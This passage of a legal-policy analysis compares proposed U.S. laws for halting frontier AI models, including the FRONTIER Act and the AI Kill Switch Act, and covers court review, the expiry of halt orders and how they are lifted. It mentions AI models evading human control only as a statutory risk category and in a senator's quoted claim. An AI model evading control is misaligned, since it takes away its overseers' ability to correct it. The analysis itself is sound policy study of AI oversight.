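The bill sets no expiry date for an order, no test for lifting one and no standard of review, and it doesn't mention review of a later refusal to lift an order. The APA's ordinary tests would supply the standard of review, but the other gaps are harder to fill. Suppose the Secretary shuts a model down on March 1, and the developer finds the cause, fixes it by June and asks to restart. The 60 days for challenging the order ended on April 30. If the Secretary refuses, the developer could sue under the APA. The government would reply that the suit is actually a late challenge to the March order, and that the bill gives a judge no standard for judging the refusal.

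The developer could best argue that the bill requires action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, and that a total shutdown may no longer be proportionate once the developer has removed the cause. But the bill applies that requirement to the original order, and a judge might not extend it to every later decision. The Secretary would have nearly as much freedom to decide when the halt ends as Lutnick had in June.

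### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) contains much more detailed emergency powers. Republican Representative Jay Obernolte proposed it on July 23 with five original cosponsors, including Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In late August, another House member was still pressing for a committee to take up the bill in September, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*. Faisal reports that Obernolte and Trahan have since released a revised outline, so the July provisions described here may change.

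Under section 8, the Commerce Secretary may suspend a company's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving non-public help with a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. These definitions would settle some of the argument about economic loss under the example statute, because they count property damage but not a fall in share prices.

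The bill leaves the meaning of "imminent" unclear. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, so a risk could perhaps qualify even if the catastrophe is years away. A developer would reply that Congress put the power in a section on emergency orders. The parties could also dispute whether the power covers unfinished training runs, because the bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A developer could argue that a model still in training and below that number is not yet a frontier model. The government would point out that the power expressly covers "development."

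The Secretary starts with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. A provisional order lapses after 45 days or seven days after the hearing decision, whichever comes first. To continue the halt, the Secretary must issue a final order before then, with a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time.

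If nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous, these rules would produce the opposite result from the example statute for decision A. The halt would end, because it continues only if the Secretary can find, every 90 days, that the risk is still imminent and catastrophic.

No court may review a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one. If the June 2026 order had been a provisional order under this bill, it would have begun and ended while judges had almost no power over it. The bill preserves claims that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's authority under the act, violates the Constitution. It does not clearly preserve a claim that the Secretary used a valid power to punish a critic, which was one of Anthropic's winning arguments in San Francisco. Courts are reluctant to read a statute as barring constitutional claims altogether, so a judge might hear such a claim anyway,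 but the government would contest it.

A developer that wants to reach court sooner might skip the hearing, because the Secretary can then issue a final order after 10 days, which the developer can challenge in court. Skipping the hearing would be risky, because the Secretary could still wait until day 45, and only a hearing entitles the developer to see the evidence.

Once an order is final, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington. The judge must set a schedule within 10 days and may overturn the order if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. The same standard applies to a stay, so the judge would have to find the order unlawful, not just probably unlawful, which leaves little room for interim relief. A company also can't ignore a final order and contest its validity when the government sues to enforce it. The civil penalty is up to $10 million a day,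 and willful violators risk 10 years in prison.

### Asking the Secretary to lift a FRONTIER order

Each order must state the criteria for lifting it and describe a fix if one is possible. The Secretary must lift an order once those criteria are met, or once the suspended activity would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer can apply at any time to have an order lifted, and the Secretary has 14 days to answer in writing with reasons.

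This is a real decision about whether to resume, with a test that a judge could apply. The review clause covers emergency orders but doesn't mention a refusal to lift one. A court would probably review the refusal under the APA. If the court declined to, the developer would have to wait for the next renewal, which the bill expressly treats as a new final order. That wait could last up to 90 days, compared with an indefinite wait under the AI Kill Switch Act.

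A court victory could also have a far more lasting effect than in the cases from other industries. After Judge Feldman blocked the drilling moratorium in 2010, Interior replaced it with a better-explained one within three weeks. The FRONTIER Act seems to prevent this kind of replacement. A final order requires a provisional order that is still in force, and a provisional order ends as soon as the final one replaces it. The Secretary can't issue another provisional order against the same activity unless the facts are materially different. So if a judge cancelled a final order only because the Secretary had explained it badly, the Secretary might have no way to reimpose it.

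Under the same rules, if the Secretary signed a renewal one day late, the halt would end and the old evidence could not support a new halt. Officials could not use another law instead, because the bill makes section 8 the only means of limiting a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. They might try to use export controls for a different stated reason, such as diversion to a foreign military, and a judge would have to decide whether that reason was genuine.

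Judges could reduce these effects by sending a badly explained order back to the Secretary without cancelling it. Congress could do so more reliably by letting the Secretary reissue an order once, within perhaps 14 days, to fix a defect in its explanation. As drafted, the bill gives a developer who wins in court a good chance of resuming permanently.

### Pauses that end with new rules or a new law

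Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23. It would permanently ban AI that exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, temporarily pause the development of other advanced AI, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Companies would have to submit plans to the department before developing a model and get its approval before releasing one, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), Sanders argued that the companies admit AI is escaping their control and that letting them continue would be irresponsible. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill is unlikely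 to pass.

The pause would last until the new regulator "is up and running and has established clear rules and model review processes," according to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Developers could not ask a court to weigh the evidence for the pause, because Congress would have imposed it. They could challenge the regulator's rules, but winning might leave them worse off, because a court that cancels a rule normally restores the previous legal position, which here is the pause.

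Whether a court ruling against the department's rules would bring back the pause depends on the statute's wording. If the pause ends when the department "issues" its rules, a judge could hold that it ended that day and that a later ruling doesn't restore it. If it ends when rules are "in effect," cancelling them would probably bring the pause back. In that case, a developer who objected to one testing requirement would ask the judge to strike down only that requirement, or to leave the rules in force while the department corrected them.

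Opponents of AI development would have the opposite incentive. A state that thought the rules too weak could ask a court to set them all aside. If it won, the pause might continue for the whole industry without the state having to prove that any particular model was dangerous. The state would still have to show standing. Congress could avoid both problems by specifying what happens to the pause if a court sets the rules aside.

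The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), or S. 4214, would let only Congress end its moratorium, so there would be no regulatory decision to lift it that a court could review. Senator Sanders introduced the bill on March 25, and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee. It would stop companies from building or upgrading large AI data centers, which would limit future training without forbidding it. The moratorium would last until Congress passes one or more laws that require federal approval of AI products before release, protect workers from displacement, and meet several other conditions. One of those laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium.

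A later Congress could end the moratorium without meeting those conditions, such as protecting workers, because one Congress can't prevent another from changing the law. Courts would hear only constitutional claims and disputes about which sites the moratorium covers. The definition includes sites above 20 megawatts that can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack, so a company might argue that its racks fall just short. If AI became demonstrably safer, no official could act on a company's evidence, so the company would have to persuade both houses of Congress and the President.

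### Choosing the court, the evidence and the plaintiffs

Only the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act would let an official halt a particular model, so they are the easiest to compare.

| Choice | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| End of the halt | When the Secretary decides | After 45 or 90 days unless the Secretary acts |
| Earliest lawsuit | As soon as the Secretary issues the order | After a final order |
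| First court | D.C. Circuit | District court in Washington |
| Deadline for judges | None | A schedule within 10 days, but no date for a ruling |
| Access to the government's evidence | No special rule | At the hearing, everything the Secretary relied on |
| Who may sue | The company under the order | No express limit |

Sending every case to Washington would stop developers from choosing a friendlier court and prevent regional courts from interpreting a halt law differently. Going straight to the D.C. Circuit removes one stage of litigation, although Anthropic's case there still took 206 days. Neither bill requires a ruling by a fixed date. A deadline would matter most under a law whose halt orders don't expire, because a slow court can't prolong a FRONTIER order past its 90 days.

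The FRONTIER Act's rule on evidence is generous to developers because it has no exception for classified information, although the bill lets the Secretary send Congress a classified annex and redact published orders. Read literally, the rule would require the Secretary to show a developer any secret test that supported the order. A Secretary unwilling to do that might have to rely on other evidence. Congress could avoid this by letting the Secretary provide an unclassified summary instead.

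Another rule requires the finding to include a technical assessment that applies the Secretary's published methods for judging the danger, if there are any. A Secretary who has published none can skip the assessment. This gives the Secretary a reason not to publish methods, which could discourage useful preparation.

Customers might be unable to sue under the AI Kill Switch Act. In *Block v. Community Nutrition Institute* (1984), the Supreme Court held that consumers could not challenge federal milk price orders, because Congress had set up a review process for milk handlers and left consumers out. The government would cite that case against a customer like Legion LegalTech. A customer would have a better chance of getting a hearing under the FRONTIER Act.

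Automatic expiry makes it harder for opponents to challenge the end of a halt. A safety group or a state could try to challenge the Secretary's written decision to lift a FRONTIER order early. But if the Secretary lets the order expire, there may be nothing to challenge, because courts generally don't review an agency's choice not to use its enforcement powers. An official who wanted to end a halt might therefore avoid a lawsuit by waiting for the order to expire.

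### How much power should judges have?

The case for strong review rests largely on the fear that officials will use a halt against companies they dislike. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, notes that a senior Pentagon official had publicly called Anthropic's chief executive a liar with "a god-complex" a few months before the June order. Rasser, who works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, objects that a competitor's private report to a cabinet secretary led to a worldwide shutdown, and that nobody outside the government could check the evidence. He does not claim that the order was retaliation.

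Rasser proposes an independent agency whose leaders serve fixed terms. The agency would carry out a 72-hour emergency review when faced with a credible and acute threat, and could then order temporary restrictions. Independent experts would have to validate the danger, and the agency would have to issue a written determination within 30 days. The government would have the burden of proof, courts could review the result, and an order would lapse if the agency missed a deadline. Remedies would range from a patch for a narrow jailbreak to an emergency order for an acute national security threat.

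Rasser anticipates the objection that nobody can evaluate a frontier model in 72 hours. He answers that the agency would only check a specific claim, using results it already had from routine pre-release tests. That seems plausible for a jailbreak like the one in June. It is less convincing for a loss-of-control incident whose cause nobody understands, where even 30 days might be too short. Rasser acknowledges that CAISI, which would be the new agency's technical core, has only about 30 staff. If the agency missed its deadline because it was short-staffed, a dangerous model could return to use.

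The argument for narrow review is that a court could do irreversible harm by mistakenly suspending a halt. A judge who suspends a halt on its third day may be acting before the government knows what happened. Expert testers can revise their view as evidence comes in, while a judge works from a fixed record and usually has no technical training. Both bills reflect this concern by keeping a halt order in force while the company contests it.

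These are good reasons to keep judges from reweighing the technical evidence for a short halt. They don't apply to a claim that the Secretary had no power to act or was retaliating against a critic, since a judge can decide such a claim without estimating any risk. In an emergency, officials also have less time to document their reasons and can hide bad ones more easily. The FRONTIER Act would be harder to misuse if it let courts hear claims about authority or retaliation from the first day and kept its 45-day bar for disputes about the danger.

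Narrow review is much harder to justify for a halt with no end date, because the emergency that excused it will eventually pass. The AI Kill Switch Act allows early judicial review, but only of the original order. A right to apply for resumption every few months, with a stated test and a new right to sue after each refusal, would suit an indefinite halt better.
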